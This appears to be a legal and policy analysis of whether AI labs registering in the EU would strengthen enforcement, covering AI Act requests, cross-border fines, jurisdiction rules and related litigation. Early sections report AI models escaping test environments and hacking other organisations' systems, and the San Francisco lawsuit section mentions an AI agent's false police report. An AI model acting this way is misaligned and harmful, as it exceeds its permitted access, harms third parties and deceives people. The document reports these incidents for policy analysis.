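Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. His firm acts as an authorised representative for AI companies, so he writes from experience but also has a commercial interest in the subject. He says the AI Office now expects companies to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents. It also expects them to have signed the voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to comply, or to be complying by other means. It asked providers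 of models with systemic risk additional questions.

*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. It describes two sets of letters, one on the security and risks of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

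The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen explained that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So a letter in August was not necessarily a sign of suspicion. In October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The questions covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

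#### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's got into three organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told Reuters both companies had briefed them before going public. But Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Both accounts can be true if the Commission didn't pass the information on to Parliament.

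The labs also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in October. By late November it had asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the additional questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

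Both labs replied. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said officials were still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

This is already some accountability, because two companies without a European seat had to explain their security practices to a European authority, which did not accept what they chose to send as enough. But the Commission has not yet shown that it can make them change anything.

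#### Who does the work

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen said in reply to a question in the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. That is about one person for each company that got a letter, and some of those companies employ thousands. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its tasks.

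The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and hire outside evaluators, but it still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results. Moving a lab's legal seat would not provide the staff to do this.

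### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission will find the AI Act hard to apply to the July incidents because the Act mostly regulates what companies put on the market, and these models were in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service because it escaped.

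The AI Act contains several exclusions that lawyers could cite. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion would probably do little for commercial labs, since they normally develop their models to sell them.

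A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission cares, but this rule is hard to find in Article 2. For general-purpose models, the article applies based on whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market, not whether the model has affected that market. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment doesn't fit that definition well, even if the model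 ended up attacking real systems.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens in development. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

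Much then depends on when each model went on sale. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing before a provider places a model on the market. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, the exemption's wording would not cover a later test of it. According to Euronews, the lawyers object that the tests came before the models reached the EU market. Their argument looks strong for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic never released in Europe, but the Commission's looks better for one that was already on sale there.

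The labs could also object to the timing. The duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, but both incidents came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. A court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for earlier conduct. The Commission could more easily act on a misleading answer to one of its autumn requests, or on poor security practices that continued after August 2026.

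*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents. Scannell thinks the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping. If a court agrees with him, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover such escapes.

Moving the labs to Europe would not fill this gap. Article 2(8) applies equally to a French lab that tests a model in Paris and an American lab that tests one in San Francisco. If the French lab's model broke into Hugging Face, the lab's lawyers could make the same argument as Scannell. Other laws might treat the two labs differently, because Article 2(8) requires exempt testing to follow other applicable EU law, and a country's criminal law on hacking usually covers what people do on its territory. But that difference depends on where the labs run their tests, and a lab with its legal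 seat in Dublin could still run them in California.

### What would change with a European seat

If Anthropic, PBC became an Irish company, it would no longer need an authorised representative under the AI Act. People whom its products injured would have a European manufacturer to sue, but could no longer sue an importer or representative in its place. Its other duties under the AI Act, the Commission's powers over its models, the maximum fine and the testing exemption would stay the same.

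The larger effect might be political. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Bertuzzi reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, worried that Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests too. The Commission might find it easier to fine a lab that Washington did not regard as American. But Washington might still regard a lab with a European seat as American if its founders, investors and most of its staff were in the United States.

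## Can a government enforce its rules against a company that has no seat there?

A government can usually shut a foreign company out of its market, but it often can't collect a fine from a company that has no assets in the country. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to get back into Italy in 2023. X, Elon Musk's social network, complied with Brazil's Supreme Court in 2024, a few weeks after the court suspended it there. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has ignored fines from four EU countries. None of these companies had its legal seat in the country that acted against it, so the seat can't explain why they behaved differently.

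### Why a foreign court won't collect a fine

If Fernlab doesn't pay its German fine and keeps its money in California, Germany has to ask an American court to enforce it, and the court will almost certainly refuse.

American courts enforce many foreign judgments, but generally not those for taxes, fines or penalties. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, 38 states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two model laws under which courts normally recognise a final foreign judgment for money. Both model laws exclude those three categories, and courts in the other states follow an older rule to the same effect. California's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1715*, excludes any "fine or other penalty".

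The same rule applies outside America. The Federal Judicial Center's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, a guide for US judges, quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Fines raise money for public purposes, and most countries leave each state to collect its own. A German court, for example, would generally refuse to collect an American regulator's fine.

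The ways around the rule depend on the US government. Some mutual legal assistance treaties cover fines. A 2000 law also lets the US Attorney General ask a federal court to enforce certain foreign confiscation judgments, but only after deciding that doing so would serve the interest of justice. The company's legal seat doesn't change any of this. If Fernlab re-registered in Dublin but left its money in California, Germany would still need a US court to get at that money.

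Private claimants can enforce foreign judgments more easily than regulators can. The Ninth Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California's law on recognizing foreign judgments applied to an *astreinte*, a sum that a French court orders someone to pay for disobeying it. A lower court had treated the payment as a fine, but the appeals court disagreed because the French court had awarded the money to a private person to enforce a civil remedy. So although the German regulator might collect nothing from Fernlab in California, a German customer who won much smaller damages might well collect them, provided that the German court had jurisdiction by American standards and the proceedings were fair.

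### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police and security agencies. A customer uploads a picture and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The database includes many Europeans who never agreed to be in it.

Five European data protection authorities have fined the company:

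| Country | Fine | When |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | October 2022 and April 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | Decided May 2024, announced that September |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom with Italy's IrpiMedia. France's first fine had little effect. Clearview had two months to prove that it had stopped collecting French people's data without a legal basis, and it sent nothing, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board. France then added a penalty of €5.2 million. This was also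 an *astreinte*, but Clearview owed it to the state, so the California ruling would probably not help France collect it.

Greece couldn't deliver its decision to fine Clearview AI. Solomon reports that the Greek foreign ministry tried to serve the papers through the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, but nobody from the company turned up. The data protection authority then couldn't start the normal collection process, because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official said, "We don't expect to get the payment", and called the fine a way to name and shame the company. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that in 2025 a member of Italy's data protection authority was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview officially.

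Clearview's position is that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer said that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. But monitoring people in the EU is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. According to the EDPB, the Dutch authority counted Clearview's failure to appoint an EU representative as a further violation, but that is unlikely to matter to a company that has decided to ignore the whole law.

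#### The British appeal

Only in the UK did Clearview go to court. In 2023 a tribunal accepted its argument that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection authority, had no jurisdiction over it. On 6 October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed this. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) gives two reasons why the law reaches the company:

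- Monitoring behaviour can include collecting, sorting and storing data automatically for possible later use, even if no human is watching.
- The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers.

The Upper Tribunal sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, which must decide it on the basis that the Commissioner had jurisdiction. Clearview then got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026, according to the timetable in Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), and has yet to rule.

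A win for the Commissioner would settle whether Britain can make rules for Clearview. It wouldn't produce the £7.5 million fine, because Clearview has no presence in the UK, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. Still, the company has spent years fighting the case. It argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), which suggests that the order would have some force. Perhaps a company that sells to police forces doesn't want a final court ruling that it is breaking the law, but this is a guess.

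#### Going after other people

European authorities have also turned to people and organizations that are easier to reach than Clearview. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the service. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch authority warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines". The Dutch authority has also looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable.

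In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Some data protection violations are crimes in Austria, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that data protection authorities can't. If the complaint succeeds, executives could face jail, especially if they travel to Europe, so the pressure on Clearview would depend on how much its managers want to go there.

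### Unpaid fines under Britain's Online Safety Act

The British media regulator, Ofcom, has had similar trouble with other companies, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to Clearview. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British users and three were operating as before.

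One of the non-payers is 4chan, an American message board that owes £520,000. When Ofcom renewed its demand, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… spin your wheels*). 4chan has also sued Ofcom in Washington. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could turn to American courts for protection. The remark didn't decide whether an American court would enforce the fine, though Byrne calls it a defeat for Ofcom.

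Even if a site doesn't pay its fine, blocking British users achieves the law's purpose, because it stops exposing them to whatever Ofcom objected to. But the site can later lift the block. Ofcom can ask a British court for "business disruption measures", which make other companies, such as payment services or internet providers, stop dealing with a site. However, it can't get them for an unpaid fine alone if the site has blocked the UK, as Ofcom's online safety director told a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026). He suggested that Parliament change this.

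Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, could make collection harder still by letting Americans sue foreign regulators over orders that the bills' supporters consider censorship.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had much more success with OpenAI. On 30 March 2023 it ordered the company to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

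OpenAI then had no establishment anywhere in the EU (it set up its Irish one later), although it had appointed a representative there. The Garante threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A fine might have been as hard to collect from OpenAI as from Clearview, but instead of testing this, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, offered refunds to paying users, and started talks with the Garante.

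In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with these changes:

- OpenAI published a notice explaining what personal data it used to train its models and how.
- Europeans could fill in a form to object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
- Users could ask OpenAI to delete false information about them. OpenAI said that correcting it wasn't yet technically possible.
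- Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

One national authority therefore changed how an American lab treated people across Europe, even though the lab had no local office to search or bank account to freeze. This was possible partly because defying Italy might have forced OpenAI to leave the whole EU. Authorities in other countries were also considering action, and in April they formed a joint task force on ChatGPT.

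The changes were also fairly minor. OpenAI didn't have to retrain its models or stop using Europeans' data, and asking users to confirm their age isn't a very demanding check. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court. OpenAI's willingness to add notices and forms doesn't mean it would have accepted every order.

### DeepSeek in Italy

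DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, responded very differently to the same authority two years later. Its chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day.

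The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante. This argument was weak, since many Italians had been downloading the app. On 30 January the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data, and opened an investigation.

The block didn't stop people who had already downloaded the app from using it, and others could still reach the chatbot through the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its models, so anyone with suitable computers could run their own copies without sending data to China. An order about how a company handles personal data doesn't apply to those copies.

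DeepSeek did cooperate with some regulators. In South Korea it appointed a local representative, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The app returned to Korean stores in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. In Italy, it later negotiated with the competition authority, which had objected that the chatbot didn't warn users clearly enough that it could give false information. The authority closed its case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The Garante had set no end date for its own order and, by then, had not announced a settlement like the one with OpenAI.

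DeepSeek was willing to deal with foreign governments, including Italy's, on some matters. The warnings took little effort to provide. The Garante's questions were harder to resolve because they concerned the transfer of personal data to China, and changing that could have required redesigning the service.

### X in Brazil

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Musk called the orders censorship and refused to carry out some of them. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. It kept the service running for its more than 20 million Brazilian users.

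Closing the office left Moraes with no one to arrest, but it gave him another reason to act, because Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating there to have a representative. He gave X 24 hours to name one. When it didn't, he suspended the network on 30 August and ordered internet providers to block it. Anyone who got round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension.

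Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, to cover X's fines. Starlink was a separate company from X, with different shareholders, but Moraes treated them as one economic group because Musk controlled both. In September the court took about 18 million reais from the two companies' accounts, most of it from Starlink. Starlink had also said at first that it wouldn't block X for its customers, but then blocked it.

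X gave in that month. It blocked the accounts, named a representative (the same lawyer as before) and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais, roughly $5 million. Moraes let it return on 8 October.

Brazil used almost every kind of pressure available, so it's hard to say which one worked. X was losing users to rivals such as Bluesky, Starlink had a growing business to protect, and the fines kept rising. The seizure of Starlink's money should worry companies based in other countries most. A lab with no assets in a country may have a sister company that does. A court willing to ignore the separation between the two can collect from the sister company, though many courts would not go that far.

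### Laws that require someone on the spot

Many governments want a person or an office they can reach before a dispute starts. The EU's requirement is mild, because a representative under the GDPR or the AI Act mostly gives regulators someone to write to. Authorities can begin enforcement through a GDPR representative, but it is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records, according to an article on Mondaq.

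Other countries ask for more:

- **India** has required large social media companies since 2021 to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can face legal proceedings if the company breaks certain rules.
- **Turkey** passed a law in 2020 that requires large social networks to have a local representative. If a company refuses, the authorities can ban advertising on its site and then slow the site down until it is barely usable.
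- **Russia** passed a law in 2021 that requires foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a local office.

Critics call these "hostage-taking laws", because a government can threaten the local employee to make the company obey. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drugs case. WhatsApp said it didn't have the messages. Another judge freed the vice-president the next day. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials threatened to prosecute the two companies' staff in Russia.

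The objection is serious, since the threat works just as well for a bad order as for a good one. An employee in Moscow can't wait for an appeal court to decide whether the order was lawful. But a government with nobody to deal with may be unable to enforce its rules, as the Clearview case shows. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better compromise. It makes the representative liable for the company's breaches, but the representative can be a firm, so a regulator can pursue money without threatening anyone with prison. Turkey's penalties also fall more on the company's business than on its staff, although the government has used its power over social networks to suppress criticism.

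### What separates compliance from defiance

The cases differ most in what each government could take away or get hold of.

| Case | Business at stake | Money or people within reach | Other companies the government could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview in the EU | None, by its own account | None known | Possible customers |
| 4chan in the UK | British visitors | None, by its own account | Internet providers and payment services, with a court order |
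| OpenAI in Italy | Users in Italy, and potentially the whole EU | An appointed representative | OpenAI blocked the service itself |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Mostly users of a free app | None known | App stores |
| X in Brazil | More than 20 million users, and advertisers | Bank accounts, including Starlink's | Internet providers |

Enforcement seems to depend most on how much the company needs the country's market. OpenAI had little in Italy that anyone could seize, but it wanted Italian and other European customers. Clearview had already given up on selling in Europe, so it lost nothing from a ban. Clearview could do without European customers because its product only requires photographs of Europeans, which it can collect from America.

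Assets and people in the country matter more when a company is prepared to lose the market or doubts that the government will block its service. That doubt can be reasonable, because blocking a popular service also hurts the people who use it. Brazil went ahead with a block anyway, which cut off millions of its own citizens. A European government might hesitate to shut down a model that its hospitals and software firms relied on, and the lab would know that.

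A government that can't reach a company can still act through intermediaries. Apple, Google and the internet providers have offices and revenue in most countries and generally obey local orders. A government could also use the cloud companies that resell AI labs' models. But it can use an intermediary only to stop a service. It can't make an app store hand over DeepSeek's records, and no internet provider can tell the AI Office how a lab tests its models. To get information or change how a model works, the government still needs the lab to cooperate.

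These cases are only weak evidence about what an AI lab would do, because they became well known as public fights, and companies that quietly comply don't make the news. Ofcom's eleven fines are a less selective sample, but at least some fell on companies with little or nothing in Britain. The demands also varied widely. Italy asked OpenAI for notices and forms, but European authorities asked Clearview to delete much of what it sells. Clearview might have refused even with an office in Paris, and OpenAI might have refused if Italy had told it to retrain its models.

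The cases show that a government can sometimes make a foreign company change its product, pay fines and appoint a representative. Leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers and Irish subsidiaries, so in these respects they look more like X than Clearview. The cases don't show how much a legal seat would add, because none of the companies had one in the country concerned. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar companies that had a seat there and faced similar orders.

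## What would a seat in the EU add to the powers of European courts and governments?

If a lab moved its legal seat to an EU country, that country's courts could hear almost any private claim against it, including claims about what it did in California. That country's company law would also govern the lab's directors. The European Commission would gain very little, because its powers over AI models don't depend on where the provider is registered.

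In *Invite Anthropic to relocate legal headquarters to Europe*, Kugler promised that European institutions would have standing. The petition also lists Anthropic's existing offices in Dublin, Paris, Munich and Milan. Many of a government's powers over a company, such as searching its premises, depend on the company having offices like these in the country, and would be the same if the parent stayed in Delaware.

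### Suing a company at home

The EU's main rules on which country's courts hear a private dispute are in the Brussels I Regulation. Article 4 lets anyone sue a defendant in the EU country where the defendant is domiciled, wherever the dispute arose. Under Article 63, a company is domiciled where it has its registered office, its central administration or its principal place of business. Any one of these is enough, so a company can have several domiciles. (The regulation covers private claims, not a regulator's fines or orders.)

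The American "at home" rule from *Daimler v. Bauman* works in much the same way, but American judges have more freedom to turn a case away because a foreign court would be more suitable. In 1986 a New York judge turned away victims of the Bhopal gas leak in India on that ground, after they had sued the American company Union Carbide. The European Court of Justice held in *Owusu v. Jackson* (2005) that a court can't turn a case away for this reason if the defendant is domiciled in its country. The regulation now allows a court to wait for a court outside the EU, but only if a related case is already under way there.

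Suppose engineers in San Francisco make a mistake, and Fernlab's model deletes the records of a hospital in Kenya. As long as Fernlab, Inc. is a Delaware company run from California, an Irish court has no obvious ground to hear the hospital's claim against it. If Fernlab re-registered in Dublin and changed nothing else, the Irish court would have to hear the claim.

But the judge would probably apply Kenyan law, because another EU regulation, Rome II, normally requires courts to use the law of the country where the damage occurred. A European seat would therefore most help people harmed outside Europe, by giving them access to a European court, though that court would usually not apply European law.

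People harmed in Europe can mostly sue there already. Consumers can generally sue at home if a foreign company directs its business at their country, and other victims can often sue where the harm happened. A seat in the EU would give them a court that can deal with all of the harm. In *Shevill v. Presse Alliance* (1995), a libel case, the Court of Justice held that a court where the publisher was established could award damages for all of the harm, while a court relying on harm in its own country could award damages only for that harm.

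Moving to the EU would even take power away from some courts. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French citizens sue a foreigner in France over almost anything, even if the dispute has no other connection to France. Brussels I forbids using this rule against defendants domiciled in the EU, but lets anyone domiciled in France, whatever their nationality, use it against defendants domiciled elsewhere. A Parisian could therefore use Article 14 against Fernlab if its seat were in Delaware, but not if it were in Dublin.

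A European seat would also make it easier to collect a private judgment in America. Under California's law on foreign money judgments, a company organised under a foreign country's law can't object that the country's courts lacked jurisdiction over it. An office in the country has the same effect only if the claim arose from business done through that office. This would help the Kenyan hospital collect its damages in California, but it wouldn't help a regulator collect a fine like those Clearview has left unpaid.

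### Shell in London and The Hague

From 2005 to 2022 the oil company Shell had its legal seat in London and its head office in The Hague, so people could sue it in either country. Nigerian communities sued in London over oil spills in the Niger Delta, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court let their claims go ahead. Shell still faces claims from Nigerian communities and blames oil theft by criminal gangs for most of the damage, according to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*.

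In the Netherlands, the environmental group Milieudefensie and 17,379 individuals sued Shell over climate change. On 26 May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but Shell only had to make a serious effort to reduce those.

The judges relied on an unwritten standard of care in Dutch law, which they interpreted in light of human rights and the Paris Agreement on climate change. André Nollkaemper, a professor of international law in Amsterdam, said of such rulings, "It's not so easy to get these types of judgment in UK law" (Ramsay (2026), in *A legal catastrophe*).

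Dutch law applied to Milieudefensie's case against Shell because of where Shell made its climate policy, not because of its legal seat. Rome II has a special rule for environmental damage that lets victims choose the law of the country where the cause of the damage occurred, and the court found that Shell set its group's climate policy in The Hague. Because Shell's head office was there, Milieudefensie could sue in a Dutch court and rely on a favourable law.

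Shell moved its head office to London in 2022. Ben van Beurden, then its chief executive, later called the ruling "a massive contributing factor", according to Ramsay, though the Dutch dividend tax was another reason. Shell's legal seat was already in London, so it didn't move, though news reports often describe the change as Shell moving its headquarters.

The move didn't end the case, since a court that has jurisdiction when a case begins normally keeps it. In November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the court agreed Shell had to reduce its emissions but couldn't determine by what percentage. Milieudefensie (2026) therefore maintains that Shell already has a legal duty, whereas Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) states that the appeal court rejected all of the group's claims. Both descriptions are fair, because the court recognised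 a duty but didn't order Shell to do anything.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. It will check only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning well enough. Chambers expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

Milieudefensie has also filed a new case over Shell's plans to produce more natural gas, according to NL Times' *Netherlands* (2026). Shell's registered office and head office are now both in the UK, which has left the EU, so Article 4 no longer guarantees that Milieudefensie can sue Shell in a Dutch court. The case needs another connection to the Netherlands, such as harm there or the involvement of Shell's Dutch subsidiaries.

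An AI lab that followed Kugler's plan would be registered in Europe and managed from elsewhere, the reverse of Shell's arrangement before 2022. A Dutch group could sue the lab in the Netherlands over a decision to train a dangerous model. But if the lab's leaders had made that decision in San Francisco, the group couldn't argue, as Milieudefensie did, that the cause of the harm was in the Netherlands. It would probably need to show that the harm itself would happen in the Netherlands.

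Shell also shows that a company can respond to a court ruling by moving its headquarters to another country. If a country attracts a lab's headquarters, its courts gain power over the lab, but using that power may lead the lab to leave, and the courts would then have much less power over it in future cases.

### The suit against American labs in San Francisco

American courts face a similar attempt to use a broad private law against a whole line of business. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities in the San Francisco Superior Court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

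The nonprofits want the judge to stop each of these companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best one on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The nonprofits also want to bar AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable systems.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The complaint cites incidents such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

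Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI threats (Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*). California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. Even with standing, the groups would still have to prove their claims, and by 13 November no court had ruled on them.

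The San Francisco court can hear the case against most of these companies because they are run from California, which makes them at home there under *Daimler*. In a separate complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General also lists San Francisco as the OpenAI Foundation's principal place of business.

SpaceX is the hardest defendant to fit under this rule because it is a Texas company with its head office there. If its two AI entities are also run from Texas, the plaintiffs will need to connect their claims to something those entities did in California. That may not be difficult, because xAI had its main offices in Palo Alto. A federal judge in California refused to transfer another suit, brought by women over sexual deepfakes of them, to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

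If Anthropic re-registered in Dublin but kept its leaders in San Francisco, the California court would still have jurisdiction and could punish those leaders for disobeying its orders.

A state can ask for a similar order even if the company's seat and headquarters are elsewhere. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, Bot Mutiny reports. Florida has to connect its claims to Florida, but the order would affect work done in San Francisco.

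If a lab had its seat in the EU, a court there would certainly have jurisdiction over a European group's case like the one in San Francisco, but the group would still need a law as broad as California's. Dutch law might provide one in the standard of care that Milieudefensie used. Irish law is closer to English law, so a similar claim would probably be harder to win in Dublin.

### Directors and shareholders

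Company law does depend on the legal seat. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 Shell shares, sued Shell's directors in England for managing climate risk badly. The court dismissed the case before trial. ClientEarth could have brought the same case before Shell moved to London, because Shell was already an English company when its directors worked in The Hague, and they owed their duties under English law. The dismissal therefore doesn't show that the move benefited Shell, although Ramsay treats it as proof.

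ClientEarth could sue because it was a shareholder. Company law mostly gives rights to shareholders, so a lab's home government doesn't automatically get a say in how its directors behave. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, for neglecting its public purpose. At a listed company, those shareholders need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares:

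$$\$2{,}000{,}000 \div \$83 \approx 24{,}100$$

The Austrian government could afford that without Anthropic moving its legal seat. It would have standing to sue, though it would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve.

Some European countries give public officials more power over companies registered there than over companies registered elsewhere. In the Netherlands, a public prosecutor can ask the Enterprise Chamber, a special court in Amsterdam, to investigate a Dutch company in the public interest. The court can suspend directors during the investigation, as it did with the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. If Anthropic became a Dutch company, the Dutch state would gain a way to challenge its management that no European government has now.

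A French law could matter even more for AI. Since 2017 it has required large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm by their subsidiaries and suppliers. Campaigners can go to court if a plan is inadequate. They used the law against TotalEnergies, and on 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). By the same reasoning, a French lab might have to account for what its customers do with its models.

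The law covers only companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so a lab that moved its seat to Paris could still be too small to be covered. A newer EU directive will make the seat matter less. From 2029 it will require the largest companies, including foreign ones with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU, to look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and supply chains. Fernlab, with €6 billion, would be covered even if it kept its seat in Delaware.

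### What the attorneys general got from OpenAI

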